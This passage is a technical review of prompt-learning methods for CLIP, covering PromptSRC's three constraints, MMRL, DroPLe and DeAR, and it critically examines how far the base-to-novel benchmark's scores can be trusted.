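The first two terms use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The third is the KL divergence between the class probabilities with and without the learned prompts. PromptSRC adds all three terms to the cross-entropy loss and uses the same loss weights for every dataset.

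KgCoOp's penalty also uses the class vectors of a hand-written prompt as a fixed reference, but it applies only to the text encoder's output and uses the squared distance. PromptSRC also penalizes changes to the image vectors, with each image's original vector as the reference, because its prompts can change those vectors and KgCoOp's cannot. The gradient of a squared distance shrinks as the vectors get closer, while the gradient of the L1 distance stays the same size on each coordinate until the difference is zero. L1 therefore removes small deviations more thoroughly and is more tolerant of a few large ones.

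The choice of distance made little difference. When Khattak and colleagues added only the two vector penalties to the baseline, the HM was 79.17 with cosine similarity, 79.33 with squared error and 79.43 with L1. All three distances recovered most of the lost novel accuracy. Adding the KL term to the L1 version raised novel accuracy from 74.99% to 75.38% and lowered base accuracy by 0.21 points.

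The full constraint raised novel accuracy by 3.59 points and left base accuracy unchanged at 84.21%. This is a better tradeoff than KgCoOp's, which lowered base accuracy somewhat. This is possibly because deep prompts in two encoders are flexible enough to fit the base classes while staying near the original vectors, though the experiments do not test this directly.

PromptSRC adds little computation to training. It computes the frozen class vectors once, so each training step needs only one more pass through the image encoder. On SUN397, training took 9.3% longer than the baseline, and classification after training was equally fast.

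### Second constraint: averaging the prompts over training

Early in training, most prompts are still close to their random starting values. Late in training, they have become specialized in the base classes. PromptSRC's final prompt is therefore a weighted average of the prompts $P_t$ from all 20 epochs, and the weights follow a Gaussian curve with mean 15 and variance 1:

$$P^{GPA} = \sum_{t=1}^{20} w_t P_t, \qquad w_t \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(t-15)^2}{2}\right)$$

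A variance of 1 makes this curve narrow. Epoch 15 gets about 40% of the weight, epochs 14 and 16 get 24% each, and epochs 13 to 17 together get 99%. The method in effect averages these five epochs and ignores the last three, so it combines averaging with mild early stopping. PromptSRC can update a running sum after each epoch, so it does not have to store 20 prompts.

This step raised accuracy on novel classes by 0.31 points and lowered it on base classes by 0.05. Khattak and colleagues also tried other weights in the complete method. Weighting all epochs equally gave higher novel accuracy than the Gaussian (76.47% against 76.10%) but lower base accuracy (83.50% against 84.26%). The Gaussian's advantage is therefore that it preserves more of what the prompts learned about the base classes.

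### Third constraint: targets from many templates

The first constraint uses 16 different photographs per class for the prompted image encoder, but only one target vector per class for the text encoder. Khattak and colleagues saw this as an imbalance, so they replaced the single target with the average of 60 class vectors. Each vector comes from a different template in CLIP's published list, such as "a blurry photo of a {class}", "a tattoo of a {class}" or "the origami {class}". The templates are used only to produce the training target, and classification still uses the one learned prompt.

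The average target added 0.41 points on novel classes and 0.10 on base classes. The paper credits the diversity of the templates, but in one of its experiments, replacing the average with a randomly chosen template gave an HM of 79.68, no better than the 79.70 without this constraint. The gain may instead come from the averaged vector describing the class better than the vector of any one sentence.

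The ablation adds the constraints one at a time:

| Training | Base | Novel | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts in both encoders | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 |
| + agreement with frozen CLIP | 84.21 | 75.38 | 79.55 |
| + Gaussian average | 84.16 | 75.69 | 79.70 |
| + 60 templates (PromptSRC) | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |

Agreement with frozen CLIP accounts for 2.04 of the 2.46 HM points. The other two constraints are refinements.

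PromptSRC's HM is 1.42 points above MaPLe's. It gained the most on aircraft, textures, flowers and cars, at more than three points each, and scored slightly lower on pets, food and EuroSAT. Its accuracy on novel classes was higher than CLIP's on every dataset except flowers, although the lead on Caltech101, pets and cars was less than 0.1 points. When trained on ImageNet and tested on the other ten datasets, PromptSRC averaged 65.81%, below MaPLe's 66.30%.

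### MMRL, DroPLe and DeAR

Methods from 2025 and 2026 kept trainable tokens in both encoders and changed where the tokens enter, what they can affect, or how training disturbs them. Their published averages, with 16 images per class and the same CLIP backbone, are as follows:

| Method | Base | Novel | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |
| PromptSRC | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| MMRL | 85.68 | 77.16 | 81.20 |
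| DroPLe | 86.12 | 78.44 | 82.10 |
| DeAR | 85.94 | 79.73 | 82.72 |

*MMRL* (Guo and Gu, 2025) starts from a set of trainable vectors that belong to neither encoder. Separate linear maps turn these vectors into text tokens and image tokens, so neither side is derived from the other. The tokens enter only the higher layers, because Guo and Gu expect the lower layers to hold more general features. MaPLe, by contrast, puts its prompts in the first nine layers.

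MMRL also produces two vectors for each image. One comes from CLIP's class token, and a cosine penalty keeps it close to the frozen model's vector. The other comes from the added tokens and can specialize to the training data. On base classes, MMRL combines the predictions from both vectors, with a weight of 0.7 on the class-token prediction. On novel classes, it uses only the class-token vector.

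This switch suits the benchmark, which tests base and novel classes separately, but it requires knowing in advance which kind the candidate classes are. Guo and Gu report that using both vectors for all classes lowers novel accuracy from 77.16% to 73.80%, for an HM of 79.30. Using only the class token for all classes lowers base accuracy to 83.59%, for an HM of 80.25. When the same rule applies to all classes, MMRL's HM is therefore at most 0.28 points higher than PromptSRC's.

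MMRL's ablations include a second test of coupling. Mapping tokens from text to image, as in MaPLe, again improved HM, but only slightly, from 80.34 with independent tokens to 80.55. Tokens from the shared set had an HM of 81.20.

*Dropout Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduces DroPLe, a method based on dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. DroPLe applies dropout to the tokens of both encoders, including prompts, words and image patches. It estimates each token's importance from attention scores within its own encoder and across the two, then sets the dropout probability between 10% for the most important tokens and 50% for the least important.

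Dropout helped only when it was weighted by importance. Chen and colleagues' baseline, which had deep prompts in both encoders and a squared-distance penalty like KgCoOp's, scored 79.44. Adding ordinary dropout at 50% lowered the baseline's score to 77.81, while adding the weighted version raised it from 79.44 to 81.17.

DroPLe also uses a looser constraint than PromptSRC, letting the vectors differ from frozen CLIP's as long as the differences do not favour particular classes. It isolates the part of each vector that differs, computes class probabilities from that part, and pushes those probabilities towards equality during training. This brought the HM to 82.10, compared with 81.46 when Chen and colleagues instead used L1 and KL penalties like PromptSRC's.

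DeAR works at a finer scale than whole layers. Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which exchange information between tokens in parallel. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, took the heads in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder and generated a list of phrases describing what each one responds to. They then sorted the phrases into concepts and computed the entropy of the result:

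$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log_2 P_j$$

Here $P_j$ is the share of a head's phrases that belong to concept $j$. A head whose phrases all concern colour has an entropy of 0, and one whose phrases are spread evenly over four concepts has an entropy of 2. Ma and colleagues treat low-entropy heads as specialists and high-entropy heads as carriers of CLIP's general knowledge.

DeAR adds five trainable image tokens, for colour, shape, texture, object and location. A mask stops the general heads from passing information between these tokens and the original ones. A specialist head for one of the five attributes can use only the matching token, and heads with intermediate entropy can use all of them. The mask protects the general heads only partly, because the unmasked heads still alter the class token, which the general heads in the next layer use. DeAR classifies an image by a weighted sum of the similarities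 from the class token and the five attribute tokens, with weights learned on the base classes. Unlike MMRL, it applies the same rule to novel classes.

Bensaid and colleagues list DeAR's HM as the best published result for CLIP ViT-B/16 without extra data. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because Ma and colleagues give DeAR's improvement over MMRL on novel classes as 1.83 points in their text, but the averages in their table differ by 2.57. If the smaller improvement is correct, DeAR's HM is about 82.3, still slightly above DroPLe's.

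## How the test became a standard and what its scores measure

The comparison of MaPLe, PromptSRC, MMRL, DroPLe and DeAR used scores from different research groups. These scores can be compared because the groups test on the same datasets with largely the same procedure, a practice that goes back to CoOp's public code.

### How the test spread

CoOp's code came with fixed dataset splits and a sampler that uses a numbered random seed to draw the training images. The CoCoOp experiments reused this code, and Yao and colleagues built KgCoOp on the code of CoOp and ProGrad. Anyone with a new method could therefore test it by changing only the training.

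Authors could also copy older scores instead of rerunning the methods. Yao and colleagues reported new results for CoOp, but their CoCoOp scores match those in the CoCoOp paper to two decimal places on all 11 datasets.

In 2026, Bensaid and colleagues still described CoOp's 11 datasets as the standard few-shot benchmark, and they reported base-to-novel results alongside it. They checked that the sampler gave them the same training images as earlier work. ImageNet is an exception because CoOp's code reads its image files in the order the file system lists them, so the same seed can select different photographs on two machines.

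### Baselines, averages and extra data

Shared images do not guarantee comparable scores. The size of KgCoOp's improvement on novel classes, for example, depends on which CoOp result serves as the baseline:

| CoOp result | CoOp, novel | KgCoOp, novel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp paper | 63.22 | 73.60 | 10.38 |
| KgCoOp paper, results table | 67.99 | 73.60 | 5.61 |
| *MaPLe* paper, 10 epochs | 70.02 | 73.60 | 3.58 |

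Yao and colleagues use both of the first two baselines. In the introduction to their KgCoOp paper, they quote 63.22% to show how badly CoOp forgets, but in their tables they list 67.99% and compute KgCoOp's gain from that. The lower figure makes the forgetting look almost twice as bad as it was in their own experiments.

Even zero-shot CLIP, which needs no training, can vary in accuracy depending on the software. Bensaid and colleagues found that loading OpenAI's weights into the default ViT-B/16 configuration of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, replaces one activation function with another without warning. This lowered zero-shot accuracy by up to 16 points in their measurements.

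Papers also differ in how they average the HM across the 11 datasets. The CoCoOp paper averages the base and novel accuracies first, then calculates the HM from those averages. *DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from CoOp's) calculates the HM for each dataset and averages the results, which can never give a higher score. *ProCAP* scores 81.12 by DeCoOp's method and 81.33 by CoCoOp's, and some papers claim improvements of about that small difference.

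The highest scores may also depend on additional data. Bensaid and colleagues list PromptKD with ATPrompt as the best published result for CLIP ViT-B/16, with 87.1% on base classes, 81.8% on novel classes and an HM of 84.4. They mark it as using unlabelled images, text from a language model, or both. DeAR, which uses neither, has an HM of 82.7. Unlabelled images can include pictures of the novel classes, in which case the model sees those classes during training. The 1.7-point difference is therefore weak evidence about which training method is better.

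### The weight of EuroSAT

Each dataset counts for one eleventh of the average, whatever its size. EuroSAT's five novel classes therefore count as much as ImageNet's 500.

EuroSAT supplies about 35% of MaPLe's average gain over CoCoOp on novel classes. *MaPLe* reports 73.23% on EuroSAT's novel classes, compared with 60.04% for CoCoOp. This gain of 13.19 points contributes 1.20 points to the 3.45-point average gain across all 11 datasets. The average gain over the other ten datasets is 2.48 points.

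Aircraft accounts for another 31% of the lead, because MaPLe scored 35.61% there and CoCoOp only 23.71%. MaPLe is still ahead by an average of 1.43 points on the remaining nine datasets, but most of its reported lead comes from two datasets on which CoCoOp did poorly.

Aircraft and EuroSAT are also two of the noisier datasets. In DeCoOp's five-seed runs, CoCoOp's HM on aircraft was 27.87 with a standard deviation of 11.36. On EuroSAT, the standard deviations of the four trained methods ranged from 2.67 to 4.35 points. A change of 4 points on EuroSAT moves the 11-dataset average by 0.36, which is more than half the difference between DroPLe and DeAR. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise but does not remove it.

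### Knowing which half an image belongs to

Zhou, Yang and colleagues object to scoring the two halves separately, because a real application cannot know in advance whether an image shows a base or a novel class. They split the classification problem into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid \text{half}, x) \cdot p(\text{half} \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability of a class once the half is known, and the second is the probability that the image belongs to that half. The base-to-novel test measures only the first, because all the candidate classes come from the correct half.

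The CoCoOp paper had included a joint test, in which the model chooses among all base and novel names for every image. CLIP scored 65.22%, CoOp 65.55% and CoCoOp 69.13%. CoCoOp led CLIP by 3.91 points, close to its 4.13-point lead in HM. For these three methods, the separate base and novel scores were a reasonable guide to joint accuracy.

The DeCoOp experiments show that this does not always hold. They include SHIP, a method that trains a generator of artificial image features to help with classes that have no training images. These are the 11-dataset averages, in percent:

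| Method | HM | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 70.84 | 63.92 |
| CoOp | 72.14 | 65.57 |
| SHIP | 72.26 | 64.51 |
| CoCoOp | 74.72 | 67.67 |
| DeCoOp | 76.13 | 69.69 |

SHIP had a slightly higher HM than CoOp but was 1.06 points less accurate in the joint test. With the smaller ViT-B/32 image encoder, SHIP's HM was 2.12 points higher than CLIP's, but its joint accuracy was 0.45 points lower. On textures, CoOp's HM was slightly lower than CLIP's (57.22 against 57.32), but its joint accuracy was 3.62 points higher.

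The team also measured how well each model separates the two halves. They scored each image by the highest probability the model gave to any base class, then computed the AUROC, the chance that a random base image scores higher than a random novel one. CLIP averaged 80.67% and CoCoOp 78.72%. CoCoOp improved classification within each half but was slightly worse at telling the halves apart, a loss that the HM does not measure.

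DeCoOp trains for this missing step. It repeatedly sets aside some base classes, treats them as novel, and trains detectors to be confident on the remaining base classes and uncertain on those set aside. At test time, images that the detectors classify as novel go to zero-shot CLIP, and the others go to a prompt trained on base classes. This raised the AUROC to 91.57%.

DeCoOp's joint accuracy rose much less, to 2.02 points above CoCoOp's. Part of its advantage comes from a stronger zero-shot classifier, which combines several hand-written templates and scores 65.39%, compared with 63.92% for a single template. A simpler version of the idea used ordinary CLIP to choose between CLIP and CoOp for each image. It reached 68.03%, 2.46 points more than CoOp alone, so most of the improvement over CoOp doesn't require a specially trained detector.

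Joint accuracy can also mislead, because gains on base images can hide losses on novel ones. When all class names were candidates, CoOp had higher joint accuracy than CLIP but classified only 57.73% of novel images correctly, compared with 65.49% for CLIP. The joint test is more realistic, but separate accuracies for base and novel images are still needed to reveal such losses.

### Hand-written prompts and the novel classes

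According to the CoCoOp paper, the people who wrote CLIP's templates tuned them intensively for each dataset, using all the classes in the test data. These include the novel classes, which are not used to train the learned prompt, so zero-shot CLIP's novel accuracy of 74.22% is a somewhat generous baseline.

Methods that use these templates as a training target can gain the same advantage. In the official configuration that Bensaid and colleagues reran, KgCoOp pulls its class vectors towards those of the dataset's hand-written prompt. Some of KgCoOp's advantage on novel classes could therefore come from a phrase that someone chose with knowledge of those classes.

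The effect is probably small, because a phrase such as "a type of pet" describes the whole dataset and gives almost no information about particular breeds. The effect also cannot explain why, on several datasets, KgCoOp's learned prompt beats the template it was pulled towards.

### Novel classes in CLIP's training data

CLIP's 400 million training pairs are not public, but they very likely include pictures and names of the benchmark's classes. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) asked how few-shot methods would perform if CLIP had never learned about these classes. They could not retrain CLIP without those classes, so they used unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge.

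Kravets and colleagues' procedure estimates how important each of CLIP's parameters is for the dataset to forget and for several datasets to retain. It then shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the dataset to forget. Zero-shot accuracy on the forgotten classes became very low, while accuracy on other datasets fell by less than 3 points on average. They then trained each method on 1 to 16 labelled images per forgotten class and tested it on those same classes.

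Unlearning reduced CoOp's accuracy from 71.4% to 15.3% and PromptSRC's from 74.7% to 20.1%, averaged over seven datasets and all numbers of training images. With 16 images per class, the scores after unlearning were 29.2% for PromptSRC, 22.0% for CoOp, 17.5% for ProGrad, 14.6% for MaPLe, 11.2% for CoCoOp and 10.9% for KgCoOp. CoOp thus beat four methods that had improved on it in the base-to-novel test. An obvious explanation for KgCoOp's low score is that its penalty keeps the class vectors close to text vectors that unlearning has made useless. But PromptSRC has a similar constraint and still scored highest, so the penalty cannot fully explain KgCoOp's result.

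Unlearning a class only approximates never having seen it. To test the approximation, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models on ImageNet without its dogs, birds or vehicles, and compared them with models that had learned these classes and then unlearned them. Most methods scored below 15% in both cases, but this agreement is weak evidence because scores that low have little room to differ. Kravets and colleagues' own method, SEPRES, which also adds trainable vectors directly to the class vectors, scored 34.7% on unlearned birds but 17.5% on birds the model had never seen, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept useful information.

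This experiment also uses the same classes for training and testing, so it does not measure base-to-novel generalization. But it shows how much prompt learning depends on what CLIP learned in pretraining.

A more direct test uses classes whose names are absent from the training text. *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAION-Beyond, a benchmark for OpenCLIP models, which are trained on the public LAION datasets. It covers nine areas, including plants, food, landmarks and Pokémon, with 674 concepts whose names do not occur in the text of LAION-400M and 324 whose names do.

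OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy averaged 18.67% on the absent concepts and 53.38% on the present ones. Clustering the images by their vectors alone gave accuracies of 63.13% for absent concepts and 68.15% for present ones. The image encoder therefore separated the pictures fairly well, and the main problem was matching them to unfamiliar names.

The comparison is confounded because there were more absent concepts than present ones, which gave the model more possible answers to choose from. Correcting for the number of classes narrowed the difference. For models trained on the much larger LAION-5B, zero-shot accuracy was higher on the absent concepts than on the present ones. A missing name therefore does not always lead to failure, perhaps because the text encoder can sometimes use familiar parts of the name.

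Chen, Huang and colleagues then trained CoOp on four images of each absent concept. Its accuracy on those concepts rose to 58.34%, but its accuracy on the present ones fell from 53.38% to 38.24%. The base-to-novel test shows the same trade-off, although here the classes that CoOp wasn't trained on had appeared in OpenCLIP's pretraining data. Another method, which learned a new vector for the name of each absent concept, reached 77.74% on those concepts. It left accuracy on the present ones unchanged because it didn't alter any vectors that those classes use.

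In the base-to-novel test, "novel" classes are those absent from the few-shot training set. High accuracy on these classes shows that a method has preserved or improved CLIP's use of names that were probably in its pretraining data. It is weak evidence that the method would recognize classes absent from that data.

### The same overfitting without prompts

Other ways of adapting CLIP also lose accuracy on untrained classes, as CoOp does. CLIP-LoRA trains small low-rank changes to the attention weights of both encoders instead of adding prompt vectors. Its published averages on the base-to-novel test are 85.32% on base classes and 70.63% on novel ones, for an HM of 77.28. These averages are 15.98 points above zero-shot CLIP on base classes and 3.59 points below it on novel ones.

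These figures are close to the 84.21% and 71.79% of PromptSRC's unconstrained baseline. In the LAION-Beyond experiments, an adapter (a small trainable layer placed after the encoders) also lowered accuracy on present concepts, from 53.38% to 46.73%. The common cause is probably that the training loss covers only the base classes, whichever parameters are trained.

### A stronger backbone and a simple classifier

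Almost all published scores come from the original CLIP, so it was unclear whether the methods would still help a better model. Bensaid and colleagues ran CoOp, KgCoOp and PromptSRC on the ViT-B/16 version of PE-Core. They compared all three with TASP, a logistic regression on frozen image vectors that treats each class name as an extra training example.

TASP handles only the base classes. It has no images of the novel ones, so it classifies them with the unchanged zero-shot model. The researchers tried two ways of extending the trained classifier to novel classes, but plain zero-shot prediction did better on validation data both times. These are their averages over the 11 datasets, in percent:

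| Method | Backbone | Base | Novel | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | PE-Core | 89.2 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| KgCoOp | PE-Core | 88.6 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| PromptSRC | PE-Core | 90.2 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| TASP with zero-shot | PE-Core | 89.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| TASP with zero-shot | PE-Core-L | 92.7 | 88.9 | 90.8 |

TASP's novel accuracy equals the zero-shot model's by construction, so 85.8% is the baseline for the three prompt methods. CoOp scored 4.5 points below it, KgCoOp 1.0 point above and PromptSRC 0.5 points above. Regularizing towards the hand-written prompt therefore still corrected CoOp's overfitting on a much stronger model, and slightly improved on zero-shot prediction.

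PromptSRC's result is less certain than KgCoOp's, which averages three seeds. With its original learning rate and batch size, PromptSRC was unstable on PE-Core, and in 20 runs its loss returned to the level of random guessing. Bensaid and colleagues repeated each of these runs once and excluded the 14 that failed again from the averages, which favours PromptSRC. They report one valid seed for the base-to-novel result, which is too few to establish PromptSRC's lead of 0.4 HM points over TASP.

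TASP scored almost as high as PromptSRC with far less compute. With the image vectors already computed, it trained in about 0.1 seconds on a typical dataset, compared with a median of 32 minutes for CoOp on the same graphics card. But TASP, like MMRL, classifies the two halves differently, so it must be told which half an image belongs to.

Separate scoring also lets a method raise its HM without improving accuracy on novel classes. When TASP combined CLIP with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text, its base accuracy reached 88.8%, but its novel accuracy stayed at CLIP's zero-shot level of 74.3%. Its HM of 80.9 is higher than PromptSRC's 79.97 on CLIP, even though PromptSRC is almost 2 points better on novel classes.

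Bensaid and colleagues conclude that the base-to-novel test measures the zero-shot quality of the text side of the model. This is largely right for comparisons between backbones. Moving from CLIP to PE-Core raised zero-shot novel accuracy by 11.6 points, and the larger PE-Core-L added another 3.1 points. No prompt method in their experiments produced gains close to that size, so a record score on a new backbone may have little to do with the method.

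The claim is too strong for comparisons on a single backbone. On PE-Core, KgCoOp and CoOp share the same frozen text encoder, yet their novel accuracies differ by 5.5 points. Among the methods without extra data that Bensaid and colleagues list for CLIP ViT-B/16, novel accuracy ranges from 63.2% for CoOp to 79.7% for DeAR, compared with 74.2% for zero-shot CLIP. They acknowledge this when they write that adapting the text side helps with unseen classes. When the backbone is fixed and the baselines are trained equally well, the novel score does measure how training has changed CLIP's use of class names.
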